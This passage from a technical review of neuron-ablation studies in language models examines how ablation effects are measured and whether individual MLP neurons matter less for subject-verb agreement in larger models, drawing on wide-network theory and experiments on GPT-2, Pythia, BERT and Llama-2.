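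Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured the effect of ablation by the drop in accuracy. Ablating the 1 percent of residual units most responsive to a grammatical pattern lowered average accuracy over all of BLiMP by 12.72 points in Mistral-7B but by only 0.76 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. The two models are about the same size, so size can't explain the difference. The units in DeepSeek may have contributed less to the gap in probability between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, or that gap may have been larger before ablation. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. Across all seven models, the average loss was 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 for random units, so more than a fifth of the measured effect is what removing any 1 percent of units would cause.

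### KL divergence and perplexity

Some measures take in the model's entire output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities P of all words before an edit with their probabilities Q after it:

KL = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

The KL divergence is zero if the model's predictions don't change and positive otherwise, whether the change helps or harms grammar. Suppose a model gives "runs" a probability of 0.30 and "run" 0.01 after a singular subject. An edit that raises "run" to 0.03 by taking probability from unrelated words lowers the agreement gap by 1.1, but the KL divergence is only 0.009. Another edit halves the probability of "quickly" from 0.20 to 0.10 and raises all other words in proportion. The agreement gap stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.044, almost five times as large.

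Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the loss, which is the average negative log probability of each word-piece in the text. Agreement affects few word-pieces, so even a large change in how well the model handles it has little effect on the average. If suppression cuts the probability of the correct verb from 0.3 to 0.1 in a text of 20 word-pieces and changes nothing else, perplexity rises by less than 6 percent. Slightly worse predictions across the whole text could raise perplexity by the same amount.

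*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) corrects for general damage by subtracting the average rise in loss from ablating 20 random neuron sets of the same size. A drawback of this baseline is that a few random sets happened to include neurons the model depends on heavily, so the spread of the random results kept growing as more sets were added. At the end of training, only eight of 16 constructs had neurons whose removal did more damage than removing any of the 320 random sets used for comparison.

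### Why zero and mean ablation can disagree

Mean ablation sets a neuron's activation to its average instead of to zero, so it should give nearly the same results as zero ablation when that average is close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for weights. Replacing weights with the average of their matrix, which was tiny, had nearly the same effect as setting them to zero, and the KL divergence typically differed by about 2 percent.

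Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacement values on a single scale. For two contrasting sentences, let m be the midpoint between the neuron's two activations, and let Δ be its activation in the other sentence minus its activation in the current one. Setting the neuron to a value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the contrast between the sentences, and −1 gives the neuron the value from the other sentence. With invented activations, zero ablation on the plural sentence gives very different doses:

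| Activation, plural sentence | Activation, singular sentence | Dose from zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 10.2 | 10 | −101 |

Zero ablation is the same as a swap for the first neuron, overshoots for the second, and moves the third neuron's activation far outside its normal range. On the singular sentence, the second neuron's dose is +2, so suppression exaggerates the singular signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference sentences are balanced, but the dose still varies between pairs. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions, not grammar, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the task.

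*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* directly compares zero and mean ablation of MLP neurons. It tests five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, such as addition and science questions, none of which are about grammar. It ranks the neurons on each example with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and defines a task's circuit as the neurons in the top 10 percent on at least half of the examples. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.86 for EAP-IG circuits and 0.80 for RelP circuits. For smaller circuits, made up of neurons in the top 10 percent on at least 75 or 85 percent of examples, the correlations were between 0.91 and 0.98.

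Necessity here is the accuracy after ablating random neurons minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy. Yao and colleagues define it differently. The averages over the six tasks were as follows.

| Model | EAP-IG, zero | EAP-IG, mean | RelP, zero | RelP, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
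| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The averages suggest that the circuits matter under either ablation method, but comparisons between models are less reliable. With RelP circuits and zero ablation, all five models score between 0.48 and 0.52, which suggests that they depend on their circuits about equally. With mean ablation, the two Llama models score well below Qwen. The methods can differ in this way despite high correlations, because the correlations pool results from all models and show only that the losses tend to rise and fall together.

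### Conditions for comparing two models

A "less pronounced" effect is evidence of weaker neurons only if the experimenter tests both models on the same words and sentences, measures the change in the agreement gap, and reports the gap before the edit. The experimenter also needs to use equally effective searches to find the neurons, select sets of similar size, and shift the neurons by a comparable amount relative to their normal range. To separate the effect on agreement from general damage, the experimenter must also edit random sets of neurons of the same size.

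Niu and colleagues used the same search and the same intervention on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, but their comparison meets few of the other conditions. For singular verbs, the lower axis limits of the two plots differ by a factor of 29, but the GPT-2 set has five neurons and the LLaMA-2 set only one. If the verbs have low probabilities, these limits correspond to pushes of about 1.1 and 0.07, or 0.22 and 0.07 per neuron, which differ by a factor of about three. Much of the visible contrast between the plots could therefore come from the percentage scale and the number of neurons suppressed. This calculation assumes that the neurons' effects add up, and it uses axis limits instead of measured values, so it doesn't show how strong the neurons in either model are.

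## The argument from relative neuron importance

The explanation that Niu and colleagues give for the weaker effect in LLaMA-2 is plausible, but it depends on how a model divides the work among its neurons. They reason that if ten times as many neurons share a task, each of them should matter less. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) explain a similar finding in the same way in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*. They changed the activations of MLP neurons while models answered factual questions, and single neurons affected the answer much less in Llama-2 than in BERT. They think this is probably because BERT is smaller. But having more neurons doesn't by itself weaken the most important ones, which are the ones the search selects.

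### A definition of relative importance

Applied to any pair of forms, the earlier formula for "these" and "this" gives an MLP neuron's direct contribution to the agreement gap:

Cᵢ = mᵢ × (e_correct − e_incorrect) · vᵢ

As before, mᵢ is the neuron's activation, vᵢ is its output vector, and the e vectors score the two forms. The neuron's relative importance is the size of its contribution divided by the summed sizes of all n neurons' contributions:

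Rᵢ = |Cᵢ| / (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₙ|)

Suppose a model has four neurons that contribute 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The absolute values add up to 4, so the neurons' shares are 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5 percent. Absolute values are necessary because some neurons make the incorrect form more likely. If the signed contributions were added instead, they could cancel almost completely, and a single neuron's share could be several hundred percent. Such cancellation is probably common. In all seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested, raising a random neuron's activation was about as likely to lower the probability of the correct answer as to raise it.

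A neuron's relative importance, its share of the total, differs from its share of the gap. In the example, the contributions add up to a gap of 3, so removing the strongest neuron eliminates two thirds of the gap, although its relative importance is 50 percent. The more the contributions cancel, the more these two figures differ.

Zhao and colleagues measure how much a word's probability changes per unit of activation, which also differs from relative importance. A neuron can have a strong effect per unit and still contribute nothing to a sentence in which its activation is zero. Their finding that the effect per unit is smaller in Llama-2 is therefore only indirect evidence about relative importance.

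Like the earlier formula, the definition leaves out effects that pass through later layers. A neuron in the first layer might activate a later neuron that favours singular verbs. If the first neuron's own output vector had nothing to do with verbs, its relative importance would be close to zero even if agreement failed without it. This omission matters less for the verb neurons in the original comparison. In GPT-2, all five singular neurons and eight of the ten plural ones are in the last two of the 12 layers. LLaMA-2's only singular neuron is in the last layer, so it can influence the prediction only directly.

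The sum also excludes the attention parts and the word embedding, which contribute to the gap too. But the rescaling before the final scores doesn't affect the shares in GPT-2 or LLaMA-2, because it divides every contribution by the same number.

### Four premises

With this definition, the one-sentence explanation becomes an argument with four premises:

1. A larger model spreads the work of agreement over more neurons.
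2. The most important neurons have smaller shares in a larger model, and not only the average neuron.
3. Experimenters suppress a small number of neurons that doesn't grow with the model, instead of a fixed fraction.
4. The effect of suppressing neurons is proportional to their combined share.

If all four are true, suppression should have less effect in larger models. But the four need different kinds of support, and only part of the argument follows from the number of neurons.

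The shares add up to 1, so the average share is one divided by the number of neurons. It is 0.0027 percent in BERT and the smallest GPT-2, and 0.00028 percent in LLaMA-2-7B. This drop follows from arithmetic alone and doesn't show that more neurons contribute to agreement in the larger model. If LLaMA-2-7B used its 315,392 additional neurons only for chemistry and French, the average share would still be 0.00028 percent, but agreement would depend on as few neurons as before. Whether larger models spread agreement over more neurons has to be tested empirically.

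Whether the most important neurons' share of total importance falls in larger models is also an empirical question. The argument is weakest on this point, because the average neuron's share can fall without theirs falling. If a country's population grows tenfold, the average person's share of total income falls to a tenth of what it was, but the richest person's share may not change at all.

The claim that the number of suppressed neurons stays fixed is about the experimental method. It is true of the automatic search, but only roughly so of the hand-picked sets that Niu and colleagues finally suppressed.

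The link between share and effect is partly arithmetic. If all the suppressed neurons favour the correct form, then suppressing them directly lowers the agreement gap by

drop in gap = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₙ|) × combined share

The drop depends on the total as well as the share. Suppressing a neuron with a 10 percent share lowers the gap by 1 if the total is 10 and by 3 if the total is 30. Two models with these totals can have the same agreement gap. Contributions of 6.5 for the correct form and 3.5 against it leave a gap of 3, as do contributions of 16.5 and 13.5. A neuron could therefore have a smaller share in a larger model and still have the same effect, because the larger model has more contributions that cancel out.

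The rest of this premise is empirical, since later layers might offset or amplify the effect of losing a neuron. Zhao and colleagues found that the combined effect of several neurons is roughly the sum of their individual effects, but that this approximation becomes less accurate as the number of neurons grows.

### The share of the top neuron

A simple model shows how much depends on the way contributions are distributed. Rank the neurons by the size of their contributions, and suppose that the neuron of rank r contributes in proportion to r^(−a). The top neuron's share is then

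R₁ = 1 / (1 + 2^(−a) + 3^(−a) + … + n^(−a))

The exponent a sets how concentrated the contributions are. If a is 0, all neurons contribute equally. If a is 1, the second neuron contributes half as much as the first and the tenth contributes a tenth as much. If a is 1.5, the tenth contributes about 3 percent as much as the first. The table compares the number of neurons in BERT or GPT-2 small (36,864) with the number in LLaMA-2-7B (352,256).

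| Exponent a | Top neuron, 36,864 | Top neuron, 352,256 | Top five, 36,864 | Top five, 352,256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0027% | 0.00028% | 0.014% | 0.0014% |
| 0.5 | 0.26% | 0.084% | 0.84% | 0.27% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 7.5% | 20.6% | 17.1% |
| 1.5 | 38.4% | 38.3% | 67.7% | 67.5% |

When all neurons contribute equally, the top neuron's share falls by a factor of almost ten, just as the average does. When a is 1, it falls by only about a sixth, because the 315,392 additional neurons all rank at the bottom, where contributions are tiny. They raise the sum in the formula from 11.1 to 13.3. When a is 1.5, the sum can never exceed 2.62 however many neurons the model has, so the top neuron's share hardly changes.

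More neurons therefore imply a weaker top neuron only if the neurons contribute fairly evenly to begin with. In that case, suppressing a handful of them should have very little effect in the small model too. If all neurons in GPT-2 contributed equally, five would account for just 0.014 percent of the total. That is hard to reconcile with the clear effect Niu and colleagues saw there, unless the total is far larger than the gap.

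The table assumes that both models have the same exponent, but there is no particular reason why they should. Suppose a is 1 in the small model, so that its top neuron has a share of 9.0 percent. The top neuron in the large model has a share of only 1.7 percent if a is 0.8 there, and 19 percent, about twice the small model's share, if a is 1.2. A moderate change in concentration, in either direction, can thus affect the top neuron's share more than a tenfold increase in the number of neurons does. To explain a weaker effect in LLaMA-2, one would need to know how concentrated the contributions are in each model, not just how many neurons it has.

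It also matters whether an experimenter suppresses a fixed number of neurons or a fixed fraction. The next table shows the combined share of the top 0.1 percent (37 neurons in the smaller model and 352 in the larger one).

| Exponent a | Top 0.1 percent of 36,864 | Top 0.1 percent of 352,256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 38% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 96% |

At an exponent of 1, suppressing the top five neurons removes a smaller share of the total importance in the larger model, while suppressing the top 0.1 percent removes a larger share. Two experimenters could therefore study the same pair of models correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the effect of size.

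These figures show only which assumptions the argument needs. They are not estimates for BERT or LLaMA-2, and real contributions may not follow a power law.

### What the theory of wide networks predicts

Mathematicians have studied how the influence of a single neuron changes as a layer becomes wider. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, describe a network with one hidden layer, whose output is an average over n neurons:

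output = (1/n) × [u₁f(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + uₙf(wₙ · x + bₙ)]

Here x is the input, f is a non-linear function, and training adjusts each neuron's output weight u, input weights w and constant b. They call the factor 1/n a convenience, since one could absorb it into the output weights. The important assumption is that the values of u, w and b stay about the same size as n grows, so each neuron contributes about 1/n to the output. This is called mean-field scaling, after a method in physics that describes a gas by the density of its particles rather than their individual positions.

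Mei and colleagues prove that, when n is large and the training steps are small, training depends only on how the neurons' parameters are distributed, not on n. A wide network then resembles an opinion poll with many respondents, where the result depends on the distribution of opinions in the population and leaving out one person barely changes it.

Networks usually start training with a different scaling, which *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) describes as the default in the software library PyTorch. The initial weights after the first layer are random numbers with a typical size of 1/√n, so a single neuron's contribution to the output is also about 1/√n. This is much larger than 1/n, but about half of the contributions are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. Their squares add up to n × (1/√n)² = 1, so the output has a typical size of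 1 at any width.

Radford Neal proved in 1996 that the output of such a random network approaches a Gaussian process as the layer widens, a result that *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) restates. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The output approaches one because, as in the central limit theorem, no single term dominates the sum. Neal saw this as a drawback. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Lee, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) quotes his remark that "the contributions of individual hidden units are all negligible", so that no unit represents an important feature of the data.

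The two scalings affect relative importance in the same way, but they lead to different effects when a neuron is removed. The feed-forward layers of LLaMA-2-7B are 3.6 times as wide as those of BERT and GPT-2 small.

| | Mean-field scaling | Standard initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical contribution of one neuron | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Sum of the sizes of all contributions | about 1 | about √n |
| Relative importance of a typical neuron | 1/n | 1/n |
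| Change in relative importance from 3,072 to 11,008 neurons | falls 3.6-fold | falls 3.6-fold |
| Change in the effect of removing one neuron | falls 3.6-fold | falls 1.9-fold |

Under standard initialisation, a neuron's share thus falls faster with layer width than its effect on the output does. The premise that effect is proportional to share fails across layers of different widths, because a wider layer has more cancellation and a larger total. LLaMA-2 also has more layers, and neither prediction accounts for this because n is only the width of a layer.

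Lee and colleagues prove that if all the weights are independent Gaussian numbers of the usual size, even the largest weight shrinks to zero as the layer widens. In such a network, the most important neurons lose influence along with the average neuron, as the argument requires.

Yang and Hu show that, after initialisation, training under the standard setup requires a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, or the network's outputs blow up. With a learning rate that small, a very wide network hardly changes its internal features during training. They therefore propose a different scaling, the maximal update parametrisation, under which even an infinitely wide network learns features. For networks with one hidden layer, it is equivalent to mean-field scaling. Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2023), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, note that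 under both scalings the relative contribution of any one neuron becomes infinitesimal as the width grows. A network can therefore learn features even when each neuron contributes very little.

### Why trained models can depart from the theory

These results are about limits and hold under conditions that language models may not meet. Yang and Hu prove that the neurons in a wide layer behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution throughout training, but only if the number of training steps doesn't increase with width. They point out that a wider network can stay close to the limit for longer, which means a network of fixed width can move away from it if trained for long enough. Mei and colleagues assume that the network sees each training example only once, and they call their worked examples unrealistic. One example is an 800-neuron network that learns to tell apart two Gaussian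 distributions with the same centre.

A more direct reason for doubt is that trained weights often look heavy-tailed rather than Gaussian, meaning that very large values occur far more often than in a normal distribution. *Deep Stable neural networks* (2021) attributes this to the dynamics of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, and *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) also mentions that training can produce such weights. Whether the contribution of an individual neuron vanishes depends on the shape of the weight distribution. *Deep Stable neural networks* describes experiments in which Neal found that the contribution of single Gaussian weights vanished in very wide networks, while that of heavy-tailed weights did not.

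Lee and colleagues work out when the strongest neurons keep their influence. They give each neuron an independent random variance, which sets the typical size of all its outgoing weights. The sum of these variances stays finite as the layer widens. The largest weight shrinks to zero if this sum converges to a fixed number, but some weights stay large if the sum remains random however wide the layer becomes.

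In their simplest example, a layer has n neurons, and each neuron's outgoing weights have a variance of 1 with probability 2/n and 0 otherwise. On average, two neurons have nonzero outgoing weights, whether the layer has 3,072 neurons or 11,008. As the layer gets wider, the chance that a randomly picked neuron matters falls towards zero, but the few that do matter are just as strong.

In another example, the weights follow a horseshoe distribution, and the largest ones fall off roughly as 1/r, where r is the weight's rank. This corresponds to an exponent of 1 in the power-law model if the neurons have similar activations. As the layer widens, the top weight doesn't shrink, but the total size of all the weights slowly grows. The top neuron's relative importance therefore declines, much as it fell from 9.0 to 7.5 percent in the table, but removing the neuron has about the same effect. In such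 a network, a decline in relative importance would not explain a weaker effect of suppression.

Lee and colleagues mostly analyse random weights, so their results leave open whether a network with a few dominant neurons can also learn well. Caron and colleagues address this for networks with one hidden layer. They multiply the output of the neuron with index j by a fixed factor √λⱼ, where

λⱼ = γ/n + (1 − γ)pⱼ

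The values pⱼ decrease with j and add up to 1 (the exact formula rescales them for a layer of finite width). If γ is 1, all neurons have the same factor, 1/√n. If γ is less than 1, the first few neurons contribute noticeably at any width. Caron and colleagues prove that if γ is above 0, training a sufficiently wide network reduces its training error to zero with high probability, and that the network learns features only if γ is below 1. A value between 0 and 1 achieves both, so dominant neurons don't prevent a very wide network from being trained.

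In the experiments, pⱼ falls off as j^(−1/α), with α between 0 and 1. The factor is the square root of pⱼ, so a neuron's initial contribution falls off as j^(−1/(2α)) when γ is 0. If α is 0.5, the contribution falls off as 1/j, the middle case between a layer with evenly spread contributions and one where a single neuron supplies more than a third of the total.

The same factor also multiplies the gradient for a neuron's input weights, so a neuron with a larger factor learns faster as well as contributing more to the output. Something similar could happen in ordinary training, where the gradient for a neuron's input weights is proportional to its output weights. Neurons that start with larger output weights therefore receive larger updates, which might turn small initial differences into large ones. But Caron and colleagues build the inequality into the network and keep it fixed, so their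 results don't show that language models develop it on their own.

Language models also differ from these networks in what they learn. The theory usually assumes that the task stays fixed as the network's layers widen, so the added neurons can only share that task. A language model learns to predict all kinds of text, and a larger one learns many facts and patterns that a smaller one doesn't. Some of its additional neurons may be used for those, in which case each neuron's contribution to agreement need not shrink as the theory predicts. Heavy-tailed weights don't show how large these contributions are either, because a neuron with a large output vector contributes little to agreement if the vector points in a direction unrelated to the difference between "runs" and "run".

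## Whether single neurons have less influence in larger models

The theory of wide networks doesn't settle whether a language model's most important neurons have less influence as the model grows. The most direct test is to compare models of different sizes from one family, because they share an architecture and a training recipe. Finlayson and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in 2021, three years before Niu and colleagues published their explanation. They found that single neurons had less effect in the larger versions of GPT-2, but they studied a different kind of neuron from the ones Niu and colleagues suppressed. Studies of other tasks had more mixed results.

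### Agreement in five sizes of GPT-2

Finlayson and colleagues tested DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, and the four standard sizes of GPT-2. They sampled 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In two structures, the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The athlete confuses". The other four have one or two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The mother behind the cars approves".

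They measured the natural indirect effect of one neuron at a time by replacing its activation with the one it had when the subject's number was changed in the same sentence. They then averaged the effects of the strongest 5 percent of neurons in each layer.

The highest average effect in any layer was lower in larger models for every sentence structure, and the effects were spread over more layers. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that smaller models concentrate agreement in fewer neurons with stronger preferences. When they gave GPT-2 random weights, the effects stayed close to zero above the lowest layer, so the models must acquire these neurons in training.

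The total effect of changing the subject did not grow with model size, and for simple sentences it was similar in all five models on a log scale. DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 small had the largest total effects when adverbs separated the subject from the verb, and GPT-2 medium usually did when another noun separated them. The larger models thus had a similar overall preference for the correct verb to the smaller ones, but single neurons accounted for less of it. This is the best evidence so far that larger models spread agreement over more neurons.

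The neurons in this experiment were residual units, not MLP neurons. Finlayson and colleagues report 768 to 1,600 neurons per layer, which is the length of the running state. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, use the same method and count 25,600 neurons in GPT-2 medium, with 1,024 for each of its 24 layers and 1,024 for the word embedding. The model has 98,304 MLP neurons.

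| Model | Layers | Residual units per layer | Units in the top 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 6 | 768 | 38 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 38 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 51 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | 64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 80 |

The average effect over the top 5 percent of units can be lower in a wider layer simply because it includes more units. If one unit in a layer has an effect of 8 and all the others have none, this average is 0.21 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, although the strongest unit is equally strong in both. The lower peaks therefore don't prove that the most influential unit became weaker, which the argument from relative importance depends on.

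Residual units can also be expected to have less influence individually in wider models, for a reason that doesn't apply to MLP neurons. When the verb directly follows the subject, the model computes its prediction from the running state at the subject, so the units of the last layer must together carry the entire signal about grammatical number. A total effect of 3,000 corresponds to a shift of 8 in the log ratio. If 768 units shared this shift evenly, each would contribute 0.010, and if 1,600 units shared it, each would contribute 0.005. MLP neurons don't have to carry the entire signal, because attention and the word embedding also contribute to the prediction.

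### Width and depth

Wider layers can't fully explain the trend, because peaks were lower in GPT-2 small than in DistilGPT-2. Both models have 768 units per layer, so the average covers 38 units in each, but GPT-2 small has twice as many layers.

Depth could matter because additional layers give a model more chances to offset a changed unit, or because each layer does a smaller share of the computation. But the two models also differ in training. DistilGPT-2 was trained to reproduce another model's predictions, which might make agreement depend on fewer units regardless of depth. The other sizes don't isolate the effect of depth, since each step from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL adds both layers and units per layer.

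The Pythia family would allow a sharper test. The 1-billion-parameter model that Yao and colleagues studied is twice as wide as the 410-million-parameter model (2,048 residual units per layer rather than 1,024) but has a third fewer layers (16 rather than 24). If its units had weaker effects, greater depth could not be the reason. "Larger" is ambiguous even within this family, because the bigger model has 2.4 times as many parameters but only a third more MLP neurons.

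### Semantic roles in GPT-2 and Pythia

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, found a similar decline in MLP neurons, but for meaning rather than grammar. A semantic role is the part a phrase plays in an event. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the agent (the one who acts) and the park is the location. Other roles include time and manner.

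To test whether GPT-2 represents these roles, Griffiths and Musolesi gave it a question followed by a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" and the sentence about the dog. They left the model's layers unchanged and trained a linear read-out to mark where the answer starts and ends. The F1 score measures the overlap in words between the marked answer and the correct one.

They searched for role neurons with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They kept the directions that separated the roles and took the five neurons with the largest weights in each, up to 20 per layer. Then they set the neurons for one role to zero and, without further training, measured the score on questions about that role. For comparison, they set random neurons to zero. The table gives the average changes in F1 points over five runs.

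| Model | Parameters | Agent neurons | Random neurons (agent test) | Time neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | −9.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | −0.8 | 0.0 | −3.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | −8.3 | −0.4 | – |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | −1.5 | +0.2 | – |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | +0.5 | +0.1 | −1.2 |

In both families, suppressing the agent neurons did clear damage in the smallest model and almost none in the largest. The number of neurons suppressed can't explain this. The search could return at most 20 neurons per layer, so up to 240 in GPT-2 small (0.65 percent of all MLP neurons) and 480 in GPT-2 medium (0.49 percent), while the effect fell almost twelvefold.

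But suppressing the time neurons made little difference in GPT-2 small and lowered GPT-2 medium's score by 3.9 points, the opposite of the pattern for agents. If every neuron lost influence as models grew, the effect should have shrunk for both roles. Another likely explanation is that the search works better for some roles and models than for others. It selects neurons whose activations differ between roles, whether or not the model uses them to answer. In GPT-2 medium, it may have found the neurons that matter for time but missed those that matter for agents.

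Griffiths and Musolesi also trained four small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters excluding the word embeddings. They suppressed the neurons before training the whole model on the questions, to test whether it could learn the roles without them. Suppressing the agent neurons changed the agent score by −2.9, −1.9, +1.9 and +14.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that the agent neurons interfere with the task in the larger models. These figures are much less reliable than those for GPT-2, because each comes from a single run and the scores were very low. The smallest model's agent score was only 2.9 before suppression, so losing 2.9 points reduced it to zero. Suppressing the time neurons caused losses of 2.4, 4.9, 2.4 and 4.9 points, with no trend across model sizes.

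They report a further test as evidence that larger models are more distributed. They suppressed whole attention and feed-forward parts one at a time and counted how many parts accounted for 80 percent of the total effect on agents. The average was 11.3 parts in GPT-2 small and 21.3 in GPT-2 medium, but GPT-2 medium has 48 parts and GPT-2 small has only 24. The fraction of parts needed fell from 47 to 44 percent, and in the four small models it fell from 58 to 46 percent. Relative to the number of parts available, the effect was therefore slightly more concentrated in the larger models.

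Results for roles may not carry over to agreement, even though agents are often grammatical subjects. In "The boys were chased by the dog", the verb agrees with "boys", but the agent is the dog. The tests also differ, because agreement experiments compare two forms of the next word, which the model was originally trained to predict, while the role experiment depends on a read-out trained for the purpose.

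Earlier work also suggests that models use different neurons for grammar and meaning. Mueller and colleagues identified the 30 residual units with the largest effects on agreement in a multilingual BERT and in XGLM, a multilingual left-to-right model. They compared these units with the top units for a task about plausible meanings, such as whether an apple is more likely to be red or square. The two sets had almost no units in common, whereas different agreement structures shared many.

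### Neuron empirical gradients

Zhao and colleagues compared a much wider range of models, from BERT-base to Llama2-70B, using a measure they call the neuron empirical gradient. They asked the models factual questions with one-word answers and kept only those the model answered correctly. They then shifted the activation of one MLP neuron at a time by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer at each step. This takes 100 runs of the model for each neuron and question.

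For shifts of up to 2, the probability changed almost in a straight line for most of the neurons they examined. The empirical gradient is the slope g of the line that fits the changes best:

change in probability ≈ g × change in activation

If raising a neuron's activation by 1 increases the probability from 0.40 to 0.43, and raising the activation by 2 increases the probability to 0.46, the slope is 0.03 per unit of activation. Reducing the activation from a normal value of 2 to zero should then lower the probability by about 0.06.

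Measuring every neuron in this way would take too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues developed a method called NeurGrad, which estimates the slopes from the model's ordinary gradients. In BERT-base, they used it to find more than 1,000 neurons with slopes above 0.1 in size, which means that one unit of activation changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Slopes in Llama-2 typically lay between 0.00001 and 0.00000001. When they changed many neurons at once in Llama2-7B, the answer's probability shifted clearly only after they changed more than 2¹⁰ (1,024) neurons, or about 0.3 percent of the total. They chose these neurons at random, so the result gives little evidence about the influence of the strongest ones.

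Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, in *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, an earlier report on the same experiments, give the sum of the absolute gradients of all neurons. Dividing the sum by the number of neurons gives the average. (The report lists too few neurons for the Llama-2 models, so the table uses the counts from the later version.)

| Model | MLP neurons | Sum of absolute gradients | Average per neuron |
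|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 36,864 | 129.70 | 0.0035 |
| BERT-large | 98,304 | 214.41 | 0.0022 |
| Llama2-7B | 352,256 | 0.36 | 0.0000010 |
| Llama2-70B | 2,293,760 | 1.03 | 0.00000045 |

Within each family, the average falls as the model grows, but more slowly than the number of neurons increases. BERT-large has 2.7 times as many neurons as BERT-base, and its average is 1.6 times smaller. Llama2-70B has 6.5 times as many neurons as Llama2-7B, and its average is 2.3 times smaller. Both declines are close to the square root of the increase in neurons. Networks with standard random weights behave similarly when their layers widen. But the BERT and Llama models also differ in depth and have been trained, so the match may be a coincidence.

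The difference between the families is far larger. Llama2-7B has 3.6 times as many neurons as BERT-large, but its average gradient is about 2,100 times smaller. Even if a neuron's influence fell in proportion to the number of neurons, size would account for only a factor of 3.6. Zhao and colleagues favour size as the explanation, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the models or from how the gradient measures a neuron's influence.

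### What the slopes can hide

One possible explanation is the models' confidence. For a given effect on the log-odds, the slope is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of the correct answer, so the same neuron looks 25 times weaker at 0.99 than at 0.5. But confidence could explain the whole difference between BERT-large and Llama2-7B only if Llama-2 gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.9999 on nearly every question while BERT stayed near 0.5. It probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it.

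The unit of activation also differs between the models. On average, the lowest and highest activations for a question were −0.17 and 4.83 in BERT-base, compared with −21.6 and 7.13 in Llama2-7B, so a shift of 2 means something different in each. In Llama-2, the unit is also partly arbitrary. The model computes each activation as the product of two terms, one of which is proportional to that term's input weights. Multiplying those weights by 10 and dividing the neuron's output vector by 10 would change neither the model's predictions nor the effect of suppressing the neuron, but it would make the neuron's slope ten times smaller. Comparing slopes across families therefore can't show how much effect suppression would have in each.

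Confidence and units could also affect comparisons within a family, though probably less. The decline from Llama2-7B to Llama2-70B is also uncertain because NeurGrad's estimates correlated with the measured slopes at 0.98 in the 7B model but only at 0.78 in the 70B model. The errors Zhao and colleagues report in a later version suggest that slopes may even be larger in the 70B model than in the 7B model. The slopes therefore don't establish a consistent trend among the Llama-2 models.

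Zhao and colleagues found no small group of neurons that controls the answer while the others do nothing. When they ranked all neurons by slope and added up the slopes, the total kept rising until the last neurons. In their later version, they describe the influence as more evenly spread in Llama-2 than in BERT, which would weaken the top neurons as well as the average one, but in the earlier report they call the curves for the two families similar. Both descriptions concern factual recall, which may use more neurons than agreement does. In a separate test, they trained classifiers on the neurons' gradients. The best classifiers for grammatical tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, used 16 to 256 neurons, while those for factual recall used 512 or more.

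### Neurons that become more specialised

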